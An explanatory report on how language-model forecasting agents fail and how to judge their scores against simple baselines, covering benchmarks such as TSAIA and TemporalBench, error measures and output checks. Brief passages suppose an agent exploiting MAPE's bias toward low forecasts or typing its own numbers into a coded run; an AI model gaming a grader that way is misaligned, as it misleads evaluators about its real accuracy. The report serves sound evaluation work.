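# Why language-model agents fail at time-series forecasting, and how to read their scores against simple baselines

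## What a forecasting agent is asked to produce

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity at successive times, such as the load on an electricity grid every minute or a shop's sales every day. Time-series forecasting means estimating the next values in the list, and the horizon is the number of values to estimate. Forecasters have long used statistical models. They later added neural networks trained on numerical data and, more recently, time-series foundation models, which learn from many series in advance and then forecast a new one without retraining. Large language models, which learn mainly from text and produce text, are a newer addition.

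An agent is a language model that works in several steps and can run code or call tools. Its scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and loop of steps. Researchers define agents differently. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to make at least one decision that changes a multi-step workflow, which rules out a single prompt with a single reply. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) places the single prompt at the least agentic end of a continuous scale. Published tests include both single-prompt and multi-step systems, so it helps to check which kind produced a given score.

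"Forecasting" also covers questions about events, such as who will win an election, where the answer is a probability. Xu and colleagues explain that researchers commonly score this probability with the Brier score (its squared difference from the outcome, coded as 0 or 1) and compare it with human forecasters and prediction markets. This report is about failures on numerical series, where the answer is a list of values. Researchers score the list by its error and usually compare it with forecasts from statistical and foundation models. The task may include news as background, but the grader still scores the list of values.

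### One task from start to finish

*When LLM Meets Time Series* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TSAIA (Time Series Artificial Intelligence Assistant), a benchmark of 1,054 questions of 33 types. A program generated one example question, about electricity load, by picking a template and a data file, setting the length of the history and the forecast horizon, and adding an operating constraint.

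The instruction reads like a message from a grid operator. The user has temperature, relative humidity, wind speed and load for the past 117 minutes and wants the load for the next 12 minutes. The load must not exceed 1.0689227278350713 MW. The user also asks the agent to consider how the weather influences the load and to be as accurate as possible.

The data are 117 rows, one per minute, from 09:44 to 11:40 on 13 September 2020. The load rises from 0.923 to 1.004 and the temperature from 24.58 to 25.40, while humidity falls from 89.41 to 81.87. The weather data also stop at 11:40, so an agent that uses the temperature at 11:50 has to predict it too. The table arrives as a file, and the scaffold makes its contents available as a Python variable, so the model does not have to read it as text.

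The agent must return its forecast in a specified format. *TS-Reasoner* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the same group, includes the template for load questions. The template ends with the name of the variable that holds the history and an output requirement, for example a one-dimensional NumPy array (a flat list of numbers in Python's standard numerical library). On another TSAIA task, the prompt also requires the agent to store its answer in a variable called "predictions". A usable answer to the load question is therefore twelve numbers in one flat list. A list of thirteen numbers would fail, and so would a sensible written explanation that the load will keep rising slowly.

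To produce the forecast, the model writes Python code. The scaffold runs the code and returns the result or the error message, and the model can then revise its code, for at most six turns.

The true values stay hidden until the agent has answered. In this case they run from 1.0051 to 1.0112, rising by 0.0005 or 0.0006 every minute in an almost exactly straight line. Xu and colleagues describe two ways such values can leak: the inputs may contain information from after the forecast time, or the model's training data may include the outcomes. The second is hard to rule out here because the readings date from 2020 and come from a public dataset.

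Finally, a program grades the answer. It checks that the output has the right shape, then that the forecast stays within the load limit, and then that the MAPE, the average error as a fraction of the true values, is below 1. An answer that passes all three checks counts as a success. Ye and colleagues sort the rest into execution errors, constraint violations and low-quality outputs.

The third stage is very lenient. A MAPE of 1 means an average error as large as the load itself, so a flat forecast of 0.5 MW, about half the true load, would pass. Repeating the last reading, 1.004, twelve times would also pass, with an average error of about 0.4 per cent. A straight line through the first and last readings of the history reduces the error to about 0.05 per cent. The history therefore held a usable trend, but an agent could pass without using it.

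### Direct forecasts and coded forecasts

TSAIA is set up for coded forecasts, in which a program that the agent wrote or called computes the numbers. In a direct forecast, the language model writes the numbers itself, as text. A direct version of the load task would put the 117 readings into the prompt as digits, and the model would reply with twelve more. In the coded version, the model might write a few lines of Python that fit a trend and extend it by twelve steps, which it can do without reading most of the data.

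Both papers from the group give reasons for choosing code. In TSAIA, Ye and colleagues cite two known weaknesses of language models, which tend to end long outputs too early and handle numbers as discrete fragments of text. The *TS-Reasoner* paper adds that a series loses precision when it becomes text or an image, and that long series exceed the amount of text a model can take in. The minute-level grid files behind these questions average 872,601 time points each.

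Direct and coded forecasts fail in different ways. A direct forecast can stop after nine values or repeat the last reading to the end, while a coded forecast can fail because of bugs in the program. In one run that Ye and colleagues print, from a TSAIA task on causal links, DeepSeek-R's first program failed on a syntax error, its second used a library it had not imported, and its third worked. Code also lets an agent test its methods before it answers. The TS-Reasoner agent holds back the last tenth of each history and uses it to compare forecasting models.

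Results for direct forecasts are therefore weak evidence about coded forecasts, and vice versa. A test of direct forecasts measures how well a model continues a sequence of numbers. The score for coded forecasts depends on whether the model picks a suitable method, whether it gets the program to run, and how good the forecasting software it calls is. A model that is very bad at continuing a sequence could still do well by calling a standard statistical routine.

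An agent may use Python to print a few averages and then type twelve numbers of its own into the answer variable. This is still a direct forecast, although the run looks like a coded one, and the only way to tell is to read the code.

### Multiple-choice questions about a series

Many benchmarks that test "time-series reasoning" use multiple-choice questions and never require a list of numbers. Each question gives the model a series and has it choose whether the trend is up or down, whether volatility will rise, or which of several continuations is right. Such questions are easy to grade, and a model can answer with one letter.

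*TemporalBench* (Weng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests the same systems on multiple-choice questions and on forecasting. It runs GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in five set-ups: a plain prompt, one agent built for time series and three general agent frameworks. On power-grid series with no added context, 98 to 100 per cent of the multiple-choice runs succeeded, compared with 5 to 34 per cent of the forecasting runs. Success evidently means that the system returned a usable answer. It cannot mean a correct answer, since the plain prompt had a success rate of 100 per cent on the choice questions but an accuracy of 20.67 per cent. The set-ups also ranked differently in the two formats. CAMEL, one of the general frameworks, returned usable forecasts most often but had the lowest accuracy on the choice questions.

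ChatTS is a language model with a special encoder for time series. In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that it named the right pattern in about 60 per cent of pattern-recognition questions, but produced nothing they could score on the forecasting tasks in the same benchmark.

Part of the gap comes from the multiple-choice format. *TS-Skill* (2026), another question-answering benchmark, discusses how answer options can leak the expected unit and range, so that a model can rule out implausible options without analysing the series. Option scoring also ignores the size of an error, which is central to judging a forecast. If the true value is 5, answers of 4.8 and 100 are marked equally wrong.

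*TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 30 models and found that skill at reading a series is only weakly related to skill at predicting it. Larger language models did better at perception (a rank correlation of 0.89 with model size) but not at prediction (−0.24, not distinguishable from zero). GPT-5, given both the numbers and a plot, recognised 84.9 per cent of patterns but picked the right future values 37.8 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues made the forecasting task easier by using multiple choice, so that models wouldn't have to write numbers. An appendix reports that this version shows similar trends with model size to open-ended numerical forecasting, which gives some support to using it to compare models. But multiple-choice scores don't measure the error of a model's forecasts, or how often the model would return one.

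Newer models score only a little higher on TemporalBench's multiple-choice tasks. *TimeBraid* (2026) reports an average of 38.5 per cent for GPT-5.4, against 32.3 per cent for GPT-4o, and lists forecasting errors separately.

### Forecasts that take one line

Some forecasts need no model. Suppose a café counts its customers every morning, noon and evening, and records 10, 30, 20, 12, 32 and 22 over two days. The horizon is the three counts for the third day.

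| Forecast | Rule | Values for day three |
|---|---|---|
| Last-value | Repeat the most recent observation | 22, 22, 22 |
| Mean | Repeat the average of the history | 21, 21, 21 |
| Seasonal-naive | Repeat the last full cycle, here one day | 12, 32, 22 |

If the third day brings 14, 34 and 24 customers, the seasonal-naive forecast misses by 2 each time, while the two flat forecasts miss by more than 7 on average. The seasonal-naive forecast does better because it is the only one that accounts for the café's strong daily pattern.

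The history in the TSAIA load series covers less than two hours, so it has no full day to repeat and a daily seasonal-naive forecast is impossible. The mean forecast would be too low because the load has been rising. If the rise was steady, the mean is about 0.96 and misses by about 4 per cent, ten times the error of the last-value forecast.

A trivial forecast is any forecast that a one-line rule, such as repeating the last reading, would give, whether or not the agent used the rule. Benchmarks use the word differently. TSAIA calls a forecast "non-trivial" if its MAPE is below 1, so repeating the last reading counts as non-trivial there.

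### Invalid output and trivial forecasts

Agents fail at this task in two main ways. The first is invalid output that the grader cannot score, such as a list of the wrong length, a malformed file, or no forecast at all because the program crashed before storing one. The second is a trivial forecast, which passes every format check but adds nothing to what a one-line rule would produce.

A single accuracy figure can hide either one. In the GPT-4o runs on power-grid series, AgentScope had the lowest mean absolute error of the five set-ups that Weng and colleagues compared, at 0.28, and CAMEL came third with 0.43. But AgentScope succeeded in about one run in twenty and CAMEL in about one in three. Error can be calculated only for runs that returned something to score, so ranking these set-ups by error puts the one that failed most often first. AgentScope's few successful runs may also have been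 the easy ones.

A model's error can fall when its forecasts become trivial. Chen and colleagues replaced every value in each history with the history's mean, which left no pattern to use. The scaled error of TimeOmni-1, a language model trained for time-series reasoning, fell from 1.739 to 1.321. Nearly all its forecasts had moved towards the history mean, and for this model that reduced the error more often than it increased it. Someone who saw only the two scaled errors would conclude that the model had forecast better on the second run.

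The two failures can also produce the same score. A skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to a baseline's error, so a forecast that repeats the last value scores zero against the last-value baseline. Some graders might also give zero to any run without usable output. An agent that crashes on every task would then score the same as one that repeats the last value on every task, though the first needs its code or output format fixed and the second needs a better forecasting method.

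Separating invalid output from inaccurate forecasts requires two figures. The first is the valid-output rate, the share of runs whose output the grader can score. The second is the error on those runs, compared with the error of the one-line baseline forecasts on the same tasks.

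## Choosing simple baselines and an error measure

An error figure means little on its own. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that a percentage error of 1 per cent could be high or low, depending on the series. Anyone who runs a forecasting test therefore has to choose a measure that combines the errors into one number, and the simple forecasts that the agent has to beat.

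### The formulas

Below, x₁ … xₙ is the history, y is a true future value, f is the forecast of y, and e = y − f is the error. "Average" means the average over all steps of the horizon.

- **MAE** (mean absolute error) = average of |e|
- **MAPE** (mean absolute percentage error) = average of |e| / |y|
- **sMAPE** ("symmetric" MAPE) = average of 2|e| / (|y| + |f|)
- **MASE** (mean absolute scaled error) = MAE / Q, where Q = (|x₂ − x₁| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)
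- **RMSSE** (root mean squared scaled error) = √(average of e² / S), where S is the same as Q but with each difference squared
- **Skill score** = 1 − (MAE of the forecast / MAE of the baseline)

Q is the average error of the last-value rule when it predicts the history one step at a time. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed MASE because older measures failed on ordinary data. RMSSE is the squared-error version of MASE. The skill score also works with squared errors, as long as you score the forecast and the baseline with the same measure.

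MASE and the skill score both divide the agent's error by the error of a simple rule. MASE uses the rule's one-step-ahead error on the history, while the skill score uses the baseline's error on the same future values that the agent had to predict.

### A four-point example

Suppose the history is 10, 12, 11, 13, 12, 14 and the next four values are 13, 15, 14, 16. An agent predicts 14, 15, 14, 15.

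| Forecast | Values | MAE | Skill against last value | MAPE | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-value | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 1.0 | 0 | 6.7% | 0.625 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 16.7% | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Seasonal-naive (cycle of 2) | 12, 14, 12, 14 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 10.3% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Agent | 14, 15, 14, 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The agent misses by 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. The last-value forecast misses by 1, 1, 0 and 2, an average of 1.0. The agent's skill is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.0 = 0.5, meaning its average error is half the baseline's.

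The history moves by 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, so Q, the average move, is 1.6. The last-value forecast has a MASE of 1.0/1.6 = 0.625. The seasonal-naive forecast has a MASE of 0.94, although its error is 50% larger than the last-value forecast's. A forecast can therefore have a MASE below 1 and still be less accurate than the last-value baseline on the test window.

Conversely, MASE can make a good forecast look bad at long horizons. Predicting one step ahead is easier than predicting a hundred, so Q is small compared with any error the agent could achieve. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a random step. If the steps follow a normal distribution, the expected error of the last-value forecast grows with the square root of the number of steps ahead. Over a horizon of 100 steps, its MASE would be about 6.7, even though no other forecast has a lower expected error. Hewamalage and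 colleagues mention that Q can instead be computed from errors at the same horizon as the forecast, but they warn that this is harder to implement and interpret.

The skill score averages the errors before dividing them, which avoids undefined ratios at individual steps. At the third step, for example, the last-value forecast is exactly right, so the ratio would be zero divided by zero. Hyndman and Koehler found the same problem in a series from the M3 forecasting competition, where two consecutive observations were equal.

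Averaging error ratios over many series can also mislead. If an agent halves the baseline's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which makes the agent look worse than the baseline. Their geometric mean is 1, because it treats halving and doubling as equal and opposite. However, a single perfect forecast makes the geometric mean zero, so it is safer to publish the individual ratios too.

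The agent's score also depends on the baseline. Its skill is 0.8 against the mean forecast, 0.67 against the seasonal-naive forecast and 0.5 against the last-value forecast. Another simple rule predicts this series with no error. Each value in the history is one higher than the value two steps before, and continuing that pattern gives 13, 15, 14, 16. The agent missed this pattern, which is visible in the six values of the history, even though its skill is at least 0.5 against all three baselines.

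### Percentage errors near zero

MAPE is popular because people find percentages easy to understand. But it divides by the true value, so it is undefined when that value is zero and can become very large when it is close to zero. Suppose an agent misses ten values by 1 each. Nine of the true values are 100 and the tenth is 0.01. The first nine errors are 1 per cent each, the last is 10,000 per cent, and the MAPE is about 1,000 per cent. The agent was equally far off every time, but the last error accounts for almost all of the score. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize papers that use MAPE on series whose values lie between −1 and 1.

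Percentage errors are also meaningful only on a scale where zero means "none". A one-degree error is 100 per cent when the true temperature is 1 °C, but about 0.4 per cent when the same temperature is in kelvins.

MAPE also favours low forecasts, which is a less obvious defect. If the true value is positive, a forecast of zero has an error of 100 per cent, but the error of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit. Forecasting zero every time therefore gives a MAPE of exactly 1, which is TSAIA's pass mark. Suppose tomorrow's sales are equally likely to be 50 or 150. Forecasting the average, 100, gives an expected MAPE of 67 per cent, and forecasting 50 gives 33 per cent. An agent that understood the grading would therefore forecast the lower figure every day. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* analyses this incentive for a wide family of measures, some of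 which reward forecasts that are too high instead.

sMAPE puts the forecast into the denominator as well, which caps the error at 200 per cent, but it does not solve the problem at zero. If the true value is 0, a forecast of 0.001 and a forecast of 1,000 both score 200 per cent, and a correct forecast of 0 gives zero divided by zero. Nor is it very symmetric. When the true value is 100, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5 per cent and a forecast of 110 scores 9.5 per cent. Some versions leave out the absolute-value signs in the denominator, and Hyndman and Koehler show that these can even produce a negative "absolute" error.

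One alternative is to divide the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute true values. In the ten-value example above, this gives 1.1 per cent. MASE and RMSSE also work with zeros and negative values, and fail only if the history never changes, because then the denominator is zero. For a single series, MAE and the skill score are usually enough.

### When a one-line forecast is the best possible

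Some series leave almost no room to improve on a trivial forecast. The reasoning starts from squared error. Let Y be the future value, m its average given everything known at the time (the conditional mean), and f any forecast. Then:

expected value of (Y − f)² = variance of Y + (m − f)²

The forecaster cannot change the variance, but the second term reaches its minimum of zero when f = m, so the conditional mean is the best forecast. A trivial forecast is optimal whenever it equals the conditional mean.

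A first-order autoregressive process shows when that happens. Each value keeps a fraction phi of the previous value's distance from a long-run mean, plus a random shock that averages zero:

next value = mean + phi × (last value − mean) + shock

Taking h steps multiplies the distance by phi h times and adds shocks that average zero, so the best forecast for h steps ahead is:

mean + phi^h × (last value − mean)

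If phi is close to 1, the distance hardly shrinks and the best forecast is close to the last value. If phi is exactly 1, the process is a random walk and the last value is the best forecast at every horizon. If phi is close to 0, or h is large, the distance disappears and the best forecast is the mean.

With a mean of 100, a last value of 110 and a phi of 0.9, the best forecast is 109 for one step ahead, 103.5 for ten and 100.4 for thirty. For this process, using squared error averaged over many starting points, the highest possible skill score h steps ahead is (1 − phi^h)/2 against the last-value forecast and phi^(2h) against the mean forecast.

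| Steps ahead | Best forecast | Highest expected skill against last value | Highest expected skill against mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109.0 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 103.5 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 100.4 | 0.48 | 0.002 |

A forecaster who knew this process perfectly would score only 0.05 against the last-value forecast one step ahead, and close to zero against the mean forecast thirty steps ahead. The last-value forecast is harder to beat for the first six steps, and the mean forecast is harder from the seventh. A test that used only one of these baselines would make the same forecaster look highly skilled at some horizons and unskilled at others.

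Under absolute error the best forecast is the conditional median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below. If the shocks are symmetric, the median equals the mean and everything above still holds, except that the ceilings on skill take different values. If the data are skewed, the two can differ widely. Suppose a shop sells no units of a spare part on six days out of ten and ten units on the other four. The mean is 4 and the median is 0. A forecast of 0 has an expected absolute error of 4.0, against 4.8 for a forecast of 4, so forecasting 0 every day gives the lower MAE. But its expected squared error is higher, at 40 against 24. The agent's instructions should therefore specify which measure the grader uses, since no single forecast is best under both.

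Hewamalage and colleagues warn that practitioners may mistake a flat forecast for a fault in the model, even when it is the best forecast the data allow, because real values are never flat. F4SG's *Forecast Quality* (2026), from a training workshop, treats falling back on the historical average as the right response to a series that is too noisy, short or irregular to model.

Exchange rates come close to this limit. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) tested four machine-learning methods, each combining many decision trees, for forecasting the rate between the Canadian and US dollars. None beat the last-value forecast in a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the gap between two forecasts' errors is larger than chance would produce.

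Some flat forecasts are still mistakes. In the grid-load task described earlier, a straight-line forecast had about an eighth of the last-value forecast's error, so the load clearly changed in a predictable way that a flat forecast missed.

### How weak baselines flatter a new method

A worse baseline raises a skill score as much as a better forecast does. In the four-point example, the last-value forecast, which only repeats one number, has a skill of 0.6 against the mean forecast. Someone who published only that comparison could present it as a 60 per cent reduction in error.

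R² is a skill score in squared error, and it has this weakness because its baseline is the average of the true test values. That average is a very poor forecast for a series that wanders. In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026), the best machine-learning models reached an R² between 0.844 and 0.915, but the last-value forecast had a higher R² at every horizon.

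Studies often omit the simple baseline. *Mind the naive forecast!* (2025) finds that machine-learning studies of volatile economic and financial series mostly compare complex models with one another. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of deep-learning papers that predicted daily exchange rates over long horizons and compared their networks only with other networks. A naive forecast outperformed all of these networks.

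In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) estimate that three common practices can together make a forecast that is no better than the last value look 30 to 40 per cent better. These practices are smoothing the true values before scoring, leaving out the last-value baseline, and reporting only the best of many training runs. Sitaula and Opitz predicted the next day's close of the S&P 500 share index with linear regression and two kinds of neural network, training each configuration 30 times. They compared every model with the last-value forecast, which is hard to beat on a series this close to a random walk.

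A paper can also include a baseline but implement it badly. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, calls this the biggest problem that Bergmeir (2024) identifies in this literature in *LLMs and Foundational Models: Not (Yet) as Good as Hoped*. Papers report that a new model is better after comparing it with a classical method that nobody has tuned properly, or with only one member of what was originally an ensemble (an average of several models).

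Reported errors for DLinear, a one-layer linear model that many papers use as a baseline, can differ considerably from one run to another. Saqur and colleagues compared three results on hourly data from an electricity transformer, with a horizon of 720 hours. The mean squared error was 0.605 in the original publication, 0.743 in their own re-run and 0.839 in another group's. A new method that only matched the original result would appear to reduce the error by 28 per cent if it were compared with the weakest one.

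Saqur and colleagues also ran plain autoregression, a method from the 1950s that predicts each value as a weighted sum of recent ones. Across four datasets from electrical transformers and four horizons, an automatically tuned version had a lower error than CALF, a 2025 method built on a language model, in all 16 comparisons. TTM, a small time-series foundation model, had a lower error than autoregression in 11 of the 16 when another group re-ran it. Autoregression is still a serious baseline on these data, but their strong daily cycles suit simple methods, and Saqur and colleagues want benchmarks to cover less regular series as well. Reviewers at the NeurIPS conference objected that the paper left out large recent benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval, and that several of its complaints were already well known.

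Developers of foundation models do not appear to have published a point-by-point rebuttal of Bergmeir. The closest thing to a reply is *fev-bench*, a new benchmark by Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), several of them at Amazon. They concede that existing benchmarks often cover few domains and combine results without enough statistical care, so they offer a broader set of tasks, including some with additional input variables. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* likewise lists "reporting of suboptimal statistical models" among the faults of current practice.

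Studies disagree on whether time-series foundation models beat simple baselines. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas tested six of these models on energy, traffic and financial data and found that they outperformed the statistical baselines. But *'Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data'* (2025), Minimize Regret's summary of work by Toner and colleagues, reports that on data from Huawei's data centres the seasonal-naive forecast beat every foundation model on every dataset and horizon. The difficulty of beating a baseline can vary greatly between fields, so only a test on the data in question will show whether a model does better.

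Hyndman gives much the same advice to organisations considering these models. They should ask which statistical baselines the developer used, how the developer tuned them, and whether the baselines had the same advantages as the new model, such as ensembling. Then they should test the model on their own data, because public test data have often ended up in the models' training data. Hyndman cites a 2025 survey of 401 datasets used with 22 foundation models, only 6 per cent of which had never appeared in any model's training data. They should also consider whether a small gain in accuracy justifies a slower and more expensive system.

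### Which baselines to fix before the run

Evaluators should choose the baseline before seeing the results, because afterward they can pick one that makes the agent look good. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) lists fixing the criteria in advance among the basic principles of testing forecasts.

1. **Write down the task.** Record the horizon, the moment at which the agent makes its forecast, and the data available at that moment. The baselines must use the same data.
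2. **Choose the measure.** MAE with a skill score suits most series. Squared error is better for series with many zeros, where MAE would reward a row of zeros. MAPE is acceptable only if all values are well above a meaningful zero.
3. **Choose the baselines from the table below.** Fix the length of any cycle now, from the calendar or the history.
4. **Test the baselines on the history.** Cut the history at several earlier dates, forecast the full horizon from each cut, and average the errors. This is called rolling-origin evaluation. Name the baseline with the lowest error as the main one.
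5. **Run every baseline through the agent's grader.** Use the same tasks and publish each baseline's error next to the agent's, with the software and settings. The rule for runs without usable output also has to be in place before the first run.

| Kind of series | One-line baselines | Fitted baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Wanders without returning to a level (exchange rates, share prices) | Last-value | ARIMA |
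| Varies around a stable level | Mean and last-value; also the median if the measure is MAE | Autoregression |
| Rises or falls steadily | Last-value; straight line through the first and last readings | ETS or ARIMA with a trend |
| Repeats a daily, weekly or yearly cycle | Seasonal-naive and last-value | Seasonal ETS or ARIMA |
| Repeats a cycle and also has a trend | Last cycle plus the average change per cycle; seasonal-naive | Seasonal ETS or ARIMA with a trend |
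| Mostly zeros, with occasional demand | All zeros and mean | Simple exponential smoothing |

ETS is a family of exponential smoothing methods, which average past values and give recent ones more weight. ARIMA extends autoregression by modeling the changes between values and using past forecast errors. Standard software fits both automatically in seconds, so there is little reason to leave them out. Saqur and colleagues would also require a simple machine-learning model such as DLinear.

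The last-value forecast is worth including even for seasonal series, as the four-point example shows. On the example's six-value history, the seasonal-naive rule has an average error of 1.0 and the last-value rule 1.6, so a tester would probably choose the seasonal-naive forecast as the main baseline. But the last-value forecast does better on the four future values. An agent that scored 1.2 on those values would beat the seasonal-naive forecast and lose to the last-value forecast, which readers can see only if the tester reports both.

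Even the last-value forecast needs a definition when the target is an average over a period. If the task is to predict next month's average exchange rate, the "last value" could be last month's average or the rate on that month's last day. If the rate is a random walk, the last day's rate is the best forecast for every day of the coming month, and so for their average. Last month's average is more out of date and so easier to beat. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, surveyed earlier work on such averages and found none that compared its forecasts with the traditional random-walk benchmark.

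## Checking that the output is a usable forecast

Before calculating any error, an evaluator has to check that the agent returned the right number of values, for the right times, in a format a program can read. Agents built on models from 2024 and 2025 often failed this check, and strong models from 2026 still fail it when they have to write out hundreds of values.

### Five checks, in order

Each check assumes the output has passed the ones above it. The examples use the TSAIA grid-load task, in which the agent gets readings up to 11:40 and must return the next 12.

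1. **The output parses.** *PRICE* (2026), a study of Bitcoin price forecasts, lists typical failures, such as the token "421.5abc" or a sentence wrapped around the numbers. A strict parser rejects both. A lenient one recovers the numbers from the sentence, but it may also pick up the 12 in "here are the next 12 values". The choice can change the results, so the evaluator should publish it.
2. **It has the right number of values.** If a task has several variables, each needs its own complete list. In *Fidel-TS* (2025), a forecasting benchmark that includes such tasks, models tended to return the wrong number of variables.
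3. **The values belong to the right times and series.** A list of 12 values that starts at 11:40 instead of 11:41 has the right length, but the grader would compare every value with the wrong minute. The resulting error would be small here, because the load changes slowly, and large for a series with sharp peaks. A timestamp next to each value makes the shift visible.
4. **Every value is a finite number.** Python's standard JSON library accepts "NaN" (not a number) by default, so missing values can get through parsing. Some averaging functions then skip them, and an agent that left out the difficult steps would get a score for the easy ones alone.
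5. **The scale is plausible.** *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) traces several extreme failures to wrong units or scale, with no fault in the predicted trend. Some health reports, for example, could lead a model to confuse percentages between 0 and 8 with absolute counts.

The scale check should use only the history. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had language models predict how AI training runs would continue, and its filter for absurd forecasts never uses the true future values. The limits also need to be loose. In the load task, all the true values lie above the last reading of 1.004 MW, so limiting forecasts to the range of the history would reject a perfect answer. Adding a margin of ten times that range on either side would accept the perfect answer and still catch one given in kilowatts. Any such limit is a judgement, so it is better to flag the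 forecasts that fall outside it and count them separately than to delete them.

### How often agents pass: TemporalBench

Weng and colleagues published a detailed count of these failures in February 2026. Their benchmark, TemporalBench, uses 191 series covering shop sales, power-grid load, air pressure in a laboratory apparatus, and hospital patients' vital signs. An event divides each series into a history and a future. The agent's tasks are to interpret the history, predict the future from numbers alone, reason about the history with the help of a text, and predict the future given a description of the event.

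The benchmark's stated size of 2,775 tasks exactly matches the number of multiple-choice questions in the four domains. There appear to be two additional forecasting tasks per series, one without context and one with the event description. Each success rate below is therefore based on only 44 to 50 tasks, and a single task changes it by about two percentage points.

The table gives the percentage of successful forecasts without context for each of the five GPT-4o systems. The history and horizon come from the one example that Weng and colleagues give for each domain.

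| Domain | History, horizon | Average input (tokens) | Plain prompt | TimeSeriesScientist | AgentScope | MetaGPT | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 480, 112 | 57,895 | 98 | 43 | 42 | 91 | 93 |
| Power grid | 336, 168 | 78,397 | 14 | 26 | 5 | 16 | 34 |
| Laboratory | 66, 32 | 56,359 | 44 | 50 | 45 | 52 | 52 |
| Hospital | 50, 29 | 6,557 | 91 | 89 | 94 | 94 | 96 |

Using an agent framework did not make usable output much more likely. On the retail series, the plain prompt produced usable output most often, and two of the four agents failed to do so more than half the time. Weng and colleagues explain that general agents typically receive a series as a long string of digits in the prompt, just as a model does when prompted directly. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "agent" whether a program produced a system's numbers.

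Weng and colleagues do not formally define a successful run. AgentScope's exact success rate on grid data, 5.26 per cent, cannot be a share of 50 tasks, because each task would count for 2 percentage points. It would fit one success in 19 attempts, or three in 57, so the rates may count repeated attempts for some systems and not for others.

The appendix repeats the test with four other models from 2024 and 2025. Each cell in the next table gives the lowest and highest success rates among all five models, again without context.

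| Model | Retail | Power grid | Laboratory | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42–98 | 5–34 | 44–52 | 89–96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30–66 | 14–34 | 48–62 | 0–98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0–36 | 0–22 | 30–54 | 0–89 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0–45 | 12–68 | 52–64 | 0–98 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0–5 | 0–20 | 39–46 | 0–83 |

The zeros for hospital data all come from the plain prompt. When the prompt included the event description, the same four models succeeded on 89 to 98 per cent of the hospital tasks. The prompt or the grader is a more likely cause of the zeros than the models, because four unrelated models are unlikely to all fail every time on one version of a task and only rarely on the other.

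Other entries also look like mistakes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AgentScope and CAMEL have identical results in every column. TimeSeriesScientist has the same results with Claude as with Gemini. Two entries list a forecasting error next to a success rate of zero. The GPT-4o results are safer to rely on than the comparison between models.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

Weng and colleagues sorted the GPT-4o systems' failures, across all domains and task types, into four groups: no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, the wrong format, the wrong horizon length, and numbers so far off that the error became extreme. Wrong length was the most common failure of the general agents, accounting for more than 40 per cent of AgentScope's failures and nearly two-thirds of MetaGPT's. The plain prompt also failed mostly by producing the wrong format or length. TimeSeriesScientist, the agent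 built for time series, failed more often through bad formatting and extreme numbers.

These are shares of each system's errors, so they do not show how often each system made errors. A system that made few errors could have the largest share of length errors and still return the right length most often.

TemporalBench's forecasting errors cover only the successful runs, and they are also hard to compare because the sMAPE columns mix two scales. On retail data, the plain prompt has an sMAPE of 1.27 and AgentScope 126.27, although both have an MAE of 0.12. TemporalBench's public leaderboard lists the plain prompt's figure as 127, which suggests that the paper printed some results as fractions and others as percentages. On grid data, the plain prompt has an sMAPE of 0.60 and AgentScope 37.38. A reader who assumed that both figures were on the same scale would think the plain prompt was some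 60 times more accurate, but its error was larger, at 60 per cent against 37. The MAE columns do not have this problem, so they are the better choice for comparisons within a domain.

The leaderboard has no column for success rates, but it does include newer entries, one of which shows why a second error measure is useful. TimeClaw, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has a scaled error (RMSSE) of about 161,000 on hospital data, where the other listed values lie between 0.4 and 4. Its weighted sMAPE on the same tasks is only 9.4, which is among the better results, so the forecasts were probably reasonable. The RMSSE is probably so high because a vital sign hardly changed during the history, which makes the denominator almost zero.

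### Long inputs do not explain the failures

Prompt length alone does not explain the failures, though the agent may lose track in a very long prompt. The grid tasks had the longest inputs and the lowest success rates, and the hospital tasks had the shortest inputs and mostly the highest rates. But the plain prompt succeeded on 98 per cent of the retail tasks, whose inputs averaged 58,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and on only 44 per cent of the laboratory tasks, whose inputs were about as long.

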